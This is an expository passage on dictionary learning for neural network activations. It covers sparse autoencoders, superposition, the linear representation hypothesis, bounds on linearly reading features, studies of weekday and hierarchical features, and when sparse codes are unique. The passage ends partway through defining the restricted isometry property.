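# Dictionary learning for neural activations beyond sparse autoencoders

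## Activations, dictionaries and sparse codes

Dictionary learning methods write each vector in a data set as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a larger set, which they also learn from the data. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks apply these methods to the numbers a network computes between input and output. They hope that the learned vectors correspond to properties of the input that the network represents, such as whether a passage is in Arabic script or a parenthesis is still open. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns the vectors and a rule for the weights together. Other algorithms can learn the vectors or find the weights.

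### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given token. Inside an MLP, each number in the vector is the output of one neuron. Researchers also take activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two Pythia language models, whose residual streams are 512 and 1,024 numbers long.

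Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. An experimenter can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and feed in whatever input seems informative. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's short summary of its own research, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there is also little reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to correspond to anything meaningful.

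The usual explanation is superposition, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) took as its starting point. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning its own mixture of neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. Beyond that number, some directions must overlap, and a feature that is present affects the readings for others. A network can tolerate this interference only if few features are present at a time.

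Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough to see the arithmetic:

$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),\quad d_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}).$$

Suppose feature 1 has weight 2 and the others are absent, so the activation is $(2,0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct weights, 2, 0 and 0. Two numbers can therefore represent three features, as long as only one is present at once.

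Bricken and colleagues give an example from a real one-layer language model. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of its training tokens. They found a direction that was active mostly on such text. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the direction was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron picks out Arabic script, so examining the model neuron by neuron would have missed this feature. The direction mixes 27 neurons with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to several non-English languages. It makes sense for languages to share a neuron, because a stretch of text is rarely in two languages at once.

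Superposition probably doesn't account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain the result with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for feature A alone, the model predicts perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. They concluded that building a language model without superposition would not make it interpretable, and that decomposing the activations of a trained model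 was more promising.

### One equation, two problems

If the superposition picture is right, each activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, is approximately

$$x \approx Dz .$$

The matrix $D$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns. Each column is called an atom, is usually scaled to length one, and is a candidate feature direction. The full set of atoms is the dictionary, which is overcomplete, meaning that $m$ is larger than $d$. The code $z$ is a vector of $m$ weights, nearly all of them zero. The atoms with non-zero weights are the support of the code, and their number is its L0, written $\|z\|_0$. Many papers also add a constant vector to the right-hand side to represent what all activations have in common, which is equivalent to subtracting that vector from $x$ beforehand.

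For a collection of activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the task is then

$$\min_{D,\;z_1,\dots,z_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-Dz_i\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z_i\|_0\le k\ \text{ and }\ \|d_j\|_2=1 .$$

The condition on atom length is there because doubling an atom and halving its weight leaves $Dz$ unchanged. Without it, methods that penalise large weights would make atoms ever longer and their weights ever smaller.

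This expression leads to two problems. Sparse approximation means finding a good sparse code for one activation when the dictionary $D$ is fixed. In dictionary learning, $D$ is unknown, and its atoms have to be found from many activations. Older papers use "sparse coding" for either problem. Most classical algorithms for dictionary learning alternate between solving for the codes with the current atoms, which is sparse approximation, and improving the atoms with those codes.

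Sparse approximation is hard on its own. Because $D$ has more columns than rows, the equation $x=Dz$ normally has infinitely many solutions, and sparsity is the only criterion for choosing among them. If the right support were known, ordinary least squares would give the weights, but finding the support is difficult. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms, small by current standards, has about $4\times10^{35}$ subsets of ten atoms. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time, and few people expect one. Practical solvers either choose atoms greedily, one at a time, or replace the count of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm, which makes the problem convex.

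Sparse dictionary learning is older than its use on language models. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a sparse code for small patches of natural photographs. The atoms were localised, oriented edges, much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Engineers then used the approach to denoise and compress signals, and a few researchers tried it on word vectors and transformers. In the autumn of 2023 Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues reported that SAEs on language models yield directions that are easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Their dictionaries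 range from about 16,000 atoms to about a million, with a target of between 10 and 150 active per token. According to Google DeepMind's post announcing the release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

### The sparse autoencoder as a dictionary and a solver

An SAE has one hidden layer, wider than its input. It computes

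$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder, which turns an activation into a code. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which turns the code back into a reconstruction $\hat x$. The function $\sigma$ sets entries to zero. In the 2023 work it was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and training minimised

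$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of each weight as well as for its presence, so it shrinks the weights that survive, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, note in their survey of 138 SAE studies.

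Later designs separate the choice of atoms from the size of their weights. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest entries and zeroes the rest, which fixes the L0 in advance and makes the L1 penalty unnecessary. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind McDougall and colleagues trained, learns a threshold for each atom, keeps values above it unchanged and zeroes those below. The number of active atoms can then vary from token to token, and training can penalize the L0 directly. The L0 is a count that does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, so training has to use an approximate gradient.

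Apart from its constant term, the decoder has the same form as $x\approx Dz$, so it is a dictionary whose atoms are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Papers on SAEs often call these atoms "features" or "latents". The encoder is a solver for the sparse approximation problem. It needs very little compute, only a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off, but it must produce the whole code in one pass and cannot revise it based on the reconstruction.

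The three directions in the plane show the error this causes. Let features 1 and 2 both be present with weight 1, so that the activation is $d_1+d_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Suppose the encoder takes dot products with the atoms, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, whose encoder matrix was the transpose of the decoder. The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code after the ReLU is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. The support is correct, but both weights are half of what they should be. Changing the encoder weights doesn't solve the problem. To read feature 1 correctly at any weight, both when it is alone and when either of the others is also present, the encoder would need a vector whose dot product is 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with $d_2$ and $d_3$. No such vector exists, because the three atoms add up to zero and so their dot products with any vector must also add up to zero. A solver that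 fits the weights of the same two atoms by least squares gets exactly 1 and 1.

A dictionary can therefore be used without an SAE's encoder. Researchers can keep a trained SAE's decoder and replace its encoder with a separate optimisation for each activation, which is called per-sample inference. They can also learn the dictionary with an algorithm that never involves an encoder, or replace the encoder with an iterative solver and train the dictionary around it. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before settling on the SAE, partly because it copes with very large data sets and partly because they worried that a stronger solver might find features the model itself cannot access.

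### How to score a decomposition

Comparing these options takes some agreed measures, and each of the common ones covers only part of what people want from a decomposition.

The L0, averaged over many activations, measures sparsity. Reconstruction error is the average of $\|x-\hat x\|_2^2$. Activations vary widely in scale between layers, so papers often report the fraction of variance explained instead, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error of always guessing the mean activation. Using more active atoms makes an activation easier to reconstruct, so a fair comparison holds the L0 equal or plots the error against it.

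A small reconstruction error can still do damage if it falls on something the model needs. Loss recovered tests for this. The experimenter runs the model with the reconstruction $\hat x$ in place of $x$ at one layer and records how well it still predicts the next token. With $L$ for the average prediction loss,

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\hat x}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{x}} ,$$

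where $L_x$ is the loss of the untouched model, $L_{\hat x}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with a vector of zeros (some authors use the mean activation) in its place. If these losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 10, the loss recovered is 97%. That sounds nearly perfect, mostly because a model with a layer zeroed out is so bad. A rise of 0.2 in the loss of a language model is not small.

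Some authors therefore report the plain increase in loss. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both this increase and the variance explained for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On average across the layers of the smallest model, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original. Methods may rank differently on the two measures.

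None of this shows whether the atoms mean anything. Cunningham and colleagues scored that automatically. A language model reads passages on which an atom is active, writes a description of the atom, and uses the description to predict its activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five atoms of one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so quality is uneven even in a successful dictionary. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work but didn't find one. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it generally didn't match their own judgment of which features were interpretable, and it could favour runs with hundreds of active atoms over sparser ones. They instead used a combination of inspection, reconstruction loss, counts of how often each atom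 fired, and toy models.

Toy models are useful for testing because the true dictionary and codes are known. The experimenter invents a dictionary, draws sparse codes at random, multiplies the two to make artificial activations, and gives a method only the activations. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient. To compute it, the experimenter correlates the weights of each true latent (each invented feature) with those of every learned atom across all the samples, pairs true latents with learned atoms one to one to maximize the total absolute correlation, and averages the absolute correlations over the pairs. A score of 1 means that every true latent is paired with a learned atom whose weights correlate perfectly with its own. Some papers compare the directions of the atoms instead of their weights, which evaluates the dictionary independently of the solver. Others report the share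 of true atoms that have a close enough learned match.

A seemingly minor change in settings can sharply reduce recovery by these standards. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment with 128 true features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with $K=20$ but only 23.4% with $K=50$, where a match required an alignment of at least 0.9. A larger $K$ allows a closer reconstruction, so someone judging by reconstruction error alone could easily have preferred the worse dictionary. Researchers working with real language models are in roughly that position, because they have no list of true features to check against. The synthetic results apply to real models only to the extent that real activations are sparse sums of directions.

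## The assumption that features are directions

The equation $x\approx Dz$ rests on a conjecture about how networks store information, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Many authors use the name loosely. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, give it an exact form. An activation $x$ satisfies the hypothesis if $x=Dz$ for some dictionary $D$ with unit-length atoms $d_1,\dots,d_m$ and some code $z$ such that

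$$m\gg d,\qquad \max_{i\neq j}|d_i^\top d_j|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|z\|_0\le k\ll m .$$

The dictionary is overcomplete, its atoms are quasi-orthogonal (nearly perpendicular to one another), and the code is sparse. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) use an approximate equality instead of an exact one, which suits real data better. They also note that the definition applies to one activation at a time, so it does not specify how the features of neighboring image patches relate to each other.

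Overcompleteness leaves room for superposition, and the other two conditions keep the resulting interference under control. Taking the dot product of an activation with atom $i$ gives

$$d_i^\top x = z_i+\sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,d_i^\top d_j .$$

The sum on the right is the interference. Its terms are small because the feature directions are quasi-orthogonal, and there are few terms because the features are sparse. If no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, the interference is at most $k\varepsilon$ in absolute value.

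Without a limit on the number of non-zero weights, the equation would hold for every network and every input, because any set of atoms that spans the space can reproduce any activation exactly with at most $d$ non-zero weights. The definition doesn't fix $\varepsilon$ or $k$, so in practice the hypothesis is a matter of degree. The definition also doesn't require the atoms to mean anything to a person.

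### Why so many directions fit

At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves this with a standard random construction, which sets each coordinate of $m$ vectors to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ by a coin flip. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of $d$ random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$. The probability that its absolute value exceeds $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is below $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This bound is at most 1 when $m \le e^{d\mu^2/4}$, so the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $d\mu^2/4$.

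A common width for a residual stream is 4,096 dimensions. By this bound, about 1.8 million random directions in that space have at least an even chance of all lying within seven degrees of perpendicular to one another, with dot products below 0.12. With a limit of 0.15, which is still within nine degrees, the number is about 7 billion.

### Storing a feature and reading it

Researchers often conflate three claims about feature directions. Linear representation means that activations are weighted sums of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature $i$ has a fixed probe vector $b_i$ such that $b_i^\top x$ stays within some error $\epsilon$ of $z_i$ on every input. The steering claim is that adding a feature's direction to an activation causes the network to behave as if the feature were present. A network could store a feature in a direction that no later layer uses, in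 which case steering along that direction would have no effect.

Representation doesn't guarantee accessibility either. The three directions in the plane from the previous section already showed that a linear map can misread the weights. It can even fail to tell whether a feature is present. Consider three codes and their activations:

$$(1,3,0)\to(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{3\sqrt3}{2}),\qquad (1,0,3)\to(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{3\sqrt3}{2}),\qquad (0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)\to(-\tfrac12,0).$$

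Feature 1 is present in the first two codes and absent from the last. Because the last code's activation lies exactly halfway between the other two, no straight line can separate it from them. Yet each activation has only one code with no negative weights and at most two non-zero weights, so a nonlinear solver can recover all three codes. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a decision boundary that is straight in the space of features can become curved once the dictionary maps that space to fewer dimensions.

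The atoms in this example overlap a lot. Nearly perpendicular atoms in a larger space cause less trouble, and Garg and colleagues worked out how large the space has to be. If a nonlinear algorithm may do the reading, classical results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, show that a number of dimensions of order

$$k\log\frac mk$$

is enough for every code with up to $k$ active features. If the reading must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that the number must be at least of order

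$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk ,$$

and that order $k^2\log m$ suffices.

The square comes from the worst case, in which all the interfering overlaps have the same sign and add up. To keep the total error below $\epsilon$, each overlap must be below $\epsilon/k$, and the number of dimensions the random construction needs is proportional to the inverse square of the permitted overlap.

The lower bound rules out any much better arrangement. The dot products of all probes with all atoms form a square matrix of rank at most $d$, but a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if $d$ is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes strongly. It follows by a counting argument that some feature has at least $2k$ strong interferers. At least $k$ of these push its reading in the same direction, and an input that contains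 those $k$ features gives a wrong reading. For features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as the ReLU doesn't change the bound, so it also applies to the ReLU encoder of an SAE.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million features, of which 100 are active at once. They get about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions would be large enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear recovery.

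These figures are only scaling estimates, calculated with natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to one. A constant of 0.2 would reduce the linear figure to 4,000, and a constant of 5 would raise the nonlinear one to 4,600, so either could fall on the other side of 4,096. The lower bound for graded features doesn't apply here, because at these values it assumes a tolerated error above about 2.2, while the weights lie between −1 and 1. The bound for features that are either present or absent does apply. With a tolerated error of 0.5, the random construction from the proof would take more than two million dimensions, over two for every feature, so it doesn't help at this scale. The growth rates are more reliable than the figures. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery and nearly quadruples those needed for guaranteed linear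 reading.

That guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of active features, including the unluckiest. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less: random atoms, a set of active features chosen without regard to them, and a small probability $\delta$ that any reading is off by more than $\epsilon$. Without noise,

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

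dimensions are then enough, which is linear in $k$. For a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,000 dimensions with 100 features active and about 3,100 with 20 active. So whether a space of 4,096 dimensions allows linear reading depends heavily on how many features are active at once, and nobody knows that number for a real language model.

Linear reading also fails gradually. Suppose 100 features are active with weight 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The interference on any absent feature is roughly a normal random number with standard deviation $\sqrt{100/4096}\approx0.16$, which exceeds 0.5 about 0.07% of the time. A probe for a single feature would look excellent, but reading all million features at once, as an SAE encoder does, would produce about 700 false alarms along with the 100 real features.

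Real feature directions are probably not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions because they occur together. Each then strengthens the reading of the other, which helps when both are present but not when a text mentions Christmas in July. He also acknowledges that it is unknown how much language models rely on linear reading.

To read a feature linearly, a probe must be nearly perpendicular to the atoms of *other* features, but the atoms don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose a "cat" feature has the direction $(1,0)$ and a "happy" feature has $(0.6,0.8)$, so their dot product is 0.6. The probes $(1,-0.75)$ and $(0,1.25)$ read both features perfectly. Garg and colleagues construct large dictionaries in which all the atoms point in almost the same direction and linear probes still work. Such arrangements need long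 vectors, because if atoms and probes all have length close to one and the error is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its atom, and different atoms must be nearly perpendicular. The difference between reading and writing a feature also explains why an SAE's encoder and decoder vectors for the same feature often differ. The encoder vector reads the feature and the decoder vector writes it, so there is no reason to treat only one of them as the feature's true direction.

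### Evidence for directions

Linear structure first attracted attention in word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio found that the deeper the layer of a vision network, the more easily a linear classifier could extract image categories from it. Researchers later used probes to read sentiment and the state of a board game from language models' activations, and others changed what models wrote by adding a direction to the models' activations.

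The time of day is a well-measured example. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that named one of 22 clock hours and one of the seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's name. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance along the direction in which these activations varied most. The main axis separating the hours was at an angle of 88 degrees to the plane that separated the days, so the two were nearly perpendicular, as the hypothesis predicts.

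They then steered the model on twelve prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation at the day's name along a direction from late to early made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier, and the opposite push made it 1.1 hours later. A push of the same length in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours.

Results like these show that some features are directions that a probe can detect and that the model responds to, but not that a whole activation is a sum of a few such directions, as dictionary learning assumes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that a probe can separate the classes perfectly on its training data and still fail on combinations of features that never occurred there.

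### Days of the week in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need more than one dimension. It calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, the feature splits into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude would be independent parts, and dog breeds would be parts that never occur together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

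Because of its sparsity penalty, an SAE tends to cover an irreducible plane with many overlapping atoms, one of which is enough for each input, rather than with two perpendicular atoms used together. To look for such planes, Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the atoms of trained SAEs by similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

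Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic. In the two larger models, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

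The plane from the SAE atoms also worked. Intervening on it at layer 8 of Mistral 7B scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to the day arithmetic prompts (a more negative score means a stronger effect). When both planes were carried over to layer 6, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the directly fitted plane scored 0.03.

The idea that one feature is one direction fails here, but the equation $x=Dz$ still holds, because two perpendicular atoms $u$ and $v$ span the plane and $\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v$ reaches every point of the circle. Engels and colleagues say that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. With only these two atoms, however, neither weight can be interpreted alone, and some weights are negative. Using one atom for each day makes each weight easy to interpret, but neighbouring atoms on a regular seven-pointed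 ring are far from perpendicular, with a dot product of 0.62. Vompa defends using one atom per day, arguing that the days of the week as a set may need several dimensions, but Monday is a single point that a linear boundary can separate from the rest.

The choice between the two descriptions depends on whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues tested this in several ways and concluded that the days are better described as seven separate states.

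They reproduced the small shifts with explicit clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. When they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed at layer 2, the model's output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly between days. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes earlier in 2026, but they had steered close to the output, where few layers remain to turn a gradual change into a step.

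Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between the days either. Given a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre of the ring to one of the two days. It moved inwards along that line as the odds became more even, and at even odds its average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller. The gaps also appeared in ordinary web text. Activations for the same day were widely scattered across 32,799 excerpts, but most of the scatter came from context that shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

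On this evidence, the weekdays look much like ordinary overlapping atoms, with a weight that shrinks as the model becomes less certain. This may not hold for every curved feature, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that it does. Days are discrete, and the paper leaves continuous quantities such as colour for future work.

### Concepts within concepts

Quasi-orthogonality, the condition that all pairs of atoms be nearly perpendicular, may not hold when concepts form a hierarchy. According to Costa and colleagues, Kiho Park and colleagues found that a general concept and the more specific ones below it tend to occupy perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level often sit at the corners of a polytope and overlap. Costa and colleagues turn this into a definition in which atoms from different levels are exactly perpendicular and atoms from the same level may overlap by any amount,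 so quasi-orthogonality fails within a level. They also built an autoencoder around this pattern, which a later section describes.

A defender can choose the atoms differently. Suppose the vector for "dog" is the sum of an "animal" direction and a direction for what is particular to dogs, and "cat" works the same way. Suppose also that the three directions are perpendicular and of equal length. The full vectors for "dog" and "cat", scaled to length one, have a dot product of 0.5, but the atoms in a dictionary made of the three parts don't overlap. The code is less sparse, because every dog needs two atoms, and the weights are strongly dependent, because the dog part never appears without the animal part. A sparsity penalty favours a single merged atom for "dog", so an SAE may not find the three-part dictionary even if the network has one.

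*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the pattern differently. It takes its hierarchies from WordNet, a database that links general words to more specific ones, and predicts the geometry of word2vec embeddings from how often words appear near each other. The directions with the most variation separate the broad branches, and those with less variation separate the finer ones. The same arrangement appears in large language models. On this account the hierarchy is real, but the directions are only approximately perpendicular, and this follows from the statistics of text. Word2vec embeddings have this geometry even though word2vec has no later layers that could use a hierarchy, so finding it in a language model is weak evidence that the model reasons with it.

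### Storing items by size

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store everything they remember in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest network repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more numbers in their vector repeated almost all of them perfectly.

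Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To check, they trained a rotation of the memory vector and an assignment of its dimensions to positions, swapped one position's dimensions between two sequences, and counted how often the network then produced exactly the sequence the swap should give. They repeated the test with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Neither version worked for the smallest networks. The same search succeeded on small control networks that didn't feed their own output back in, so a weak search method probably didn't cause the failures.

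The gates that control how much of each new token enters the memory suggested another explanation. In a small network they closed gradually as the sequence went on, so that later tokens entered at a smaller scale. Csordás and colleagues then tried to replace token A with token B by adding the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied by a factor that depended only on the position. This worked at every size:

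| Numbers in the memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position stored as size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

They call these representations onions, because reading an inner layer means peeling off the outer ones. Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The number 3.72 stores three digits, and subtracting 0.2 changes the 7 to a 5 whatever the other digits are. But to read the 7, one has to remove the 3 first, because multiplying by a fixed number can't isolate the middle digit.

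If the features are statements such as "the third token is A", quasi-orthogonality fails completely, because the atoms for A in every position point the same way. Linear accessibility fails too. Csordás and colleagues argue against the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent *everything* as directions, and their result refutes it. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that many features are directions, and the networks with 512 or more numbers did give each position its own subspace. Perhaps networks store items by size only when they lack room. Language models have much more room but also far more to store, so their width alone doesn't rule out onion representations.

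The equation could still hold if the 30 token vectors are the atoms and the size of each weight indicates the token's position. In the simplified picture, this code fits the activations, and a good solver could find it. But someone who looked only at which atoms were active would learn which tokens the sequence contained but not their order.

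## When a sparse decomposition is unique

Even if activations really are sparse sums of atoms, more than one code may fit the same activation. Take three atoms in the plane:

$$a_1=(1,0),\quad a_2=(0.6,0.8),\quad a_3=(0,1).$$

The vector $(2.6,0.8)$ equals both $2a_1+a_2$ and $2.6a_1+0.8a_3$. The corresponding codes, $(2,1,0)$ and $(2.6,0,0.8)$, have the same L0 and reconstruct the vector perfectly, but one has the second feature present and the other has the third.

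The ambiguity comes from a linear dependence among the atoms, $0.6a_1-a_2+0.8a_3=0$. Adding any multiple of $(0.6,-1,0.8)$ to a code changes the weights but not the vector they produce, so $(2+0.6t,\;1-t,\;0.8t)$ is an exact code for every number $t$. An overcomplete dictionary of $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions has at least $m-d$ independent dependences of this kind, so it allows infinitely many exact codes.

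Requiring sparsity narrows the choice to the three codes above with only two non-zero weights: $(2,1,0)$, $(2.6,\,0,\,0.8)$ and $(0,\,4.33,\,-2.67)$. Ruling out negative weights, as SAEs do, removes the last one but leaves the other two. Their L1 norms are 3 and 3.4, so a solver that minimises the L1 norm returns $(2,1,0)$, even if the network actually added 2.6 of the first atom and 0.8 of the third.

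The vector $(1.2,1.6)$, however, has a unique sparsest code, $2a_2$, because every other exact code uses at least two atoms. In this dictionary, one-atom codes are unique but two-atom codes are not.

### Conditions on the dictionary

Suppose $z$ and $z'$ are two different codes for the same activation, each with at most $k$ non-zero weights. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ can have up to $2k$ non-zero weights because the two codes might have no atoms in common. So a second code can exist only if some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms is linearly dependent. Conversely, if some set of $2k$ atoms is linearly dependent, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two $k$-sparse codes for the same vector.

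The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. Every $k$-sparse code is unique exactly when

$$\operatorname{spark}(D)>2k .$$

The spark of the planar dictionary is 3, which is large enough to guarantee uniqueness for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$. In $d$ dimensions the spark can't exceed $d+1$, and atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution reach that maximum with probability one. With such atoms in 4,096 dimensions, codes with up to 2,048 active atoms would be unique.

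That number is much too optimistic for practical use because the spark reflects only exact dependence. If some atoms are *almost* dependent, two very different codes produce almost the same activation, and a little noise makes them indistinguishable. The spark is also typically intractable to compute, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out.

Mutual coherence, $\mu$, is the largest absolute dot product between any two atoms, and it is easy to compute. Quasi-orthogonality requires $\mu \le \varepsilon$.

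Consider a weighted sum of $s$ atoms. Its squared length is $\|z\|_2^2$ plus cross terms, and the cross terms total at most $(s-1)\mu\|z\|_2^2$ in absolute value. Hence

$$\|Dz\|_2^2\ \ge\ \bigl(1-(s-1)\mu\bigr)\|z\|_2^2 .$$

With $s=2k$, the right-hand side is positive for every non-zero $z$ if $k<\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$, so no $2k$ atoms are dependent and $k$-sparse codes are unique. The planar dictionary has $\mu=0.8$, which gives $k<1.125$, so the bound correctly guarantees uniqueness for only one active atom. In large dictionaries the bound is very pessimistic, because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all add up. When atoms far outnumber dimensions, $\mu$ can't fall much below $1/\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions, even an ideal arrangement of a million atoms guarantees uniqueness for only 32 active atoms. Random atoms have a coherence of about 0.12, which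 reduces the guarantee to four.

The restricted isometry property looks at groups of atoms together. A dictionary has it at order $s$ with constant $\delta_s$ if

$$(1-\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2\ \le\ \|Dz\|_2^2\ \le\ (1+\delta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

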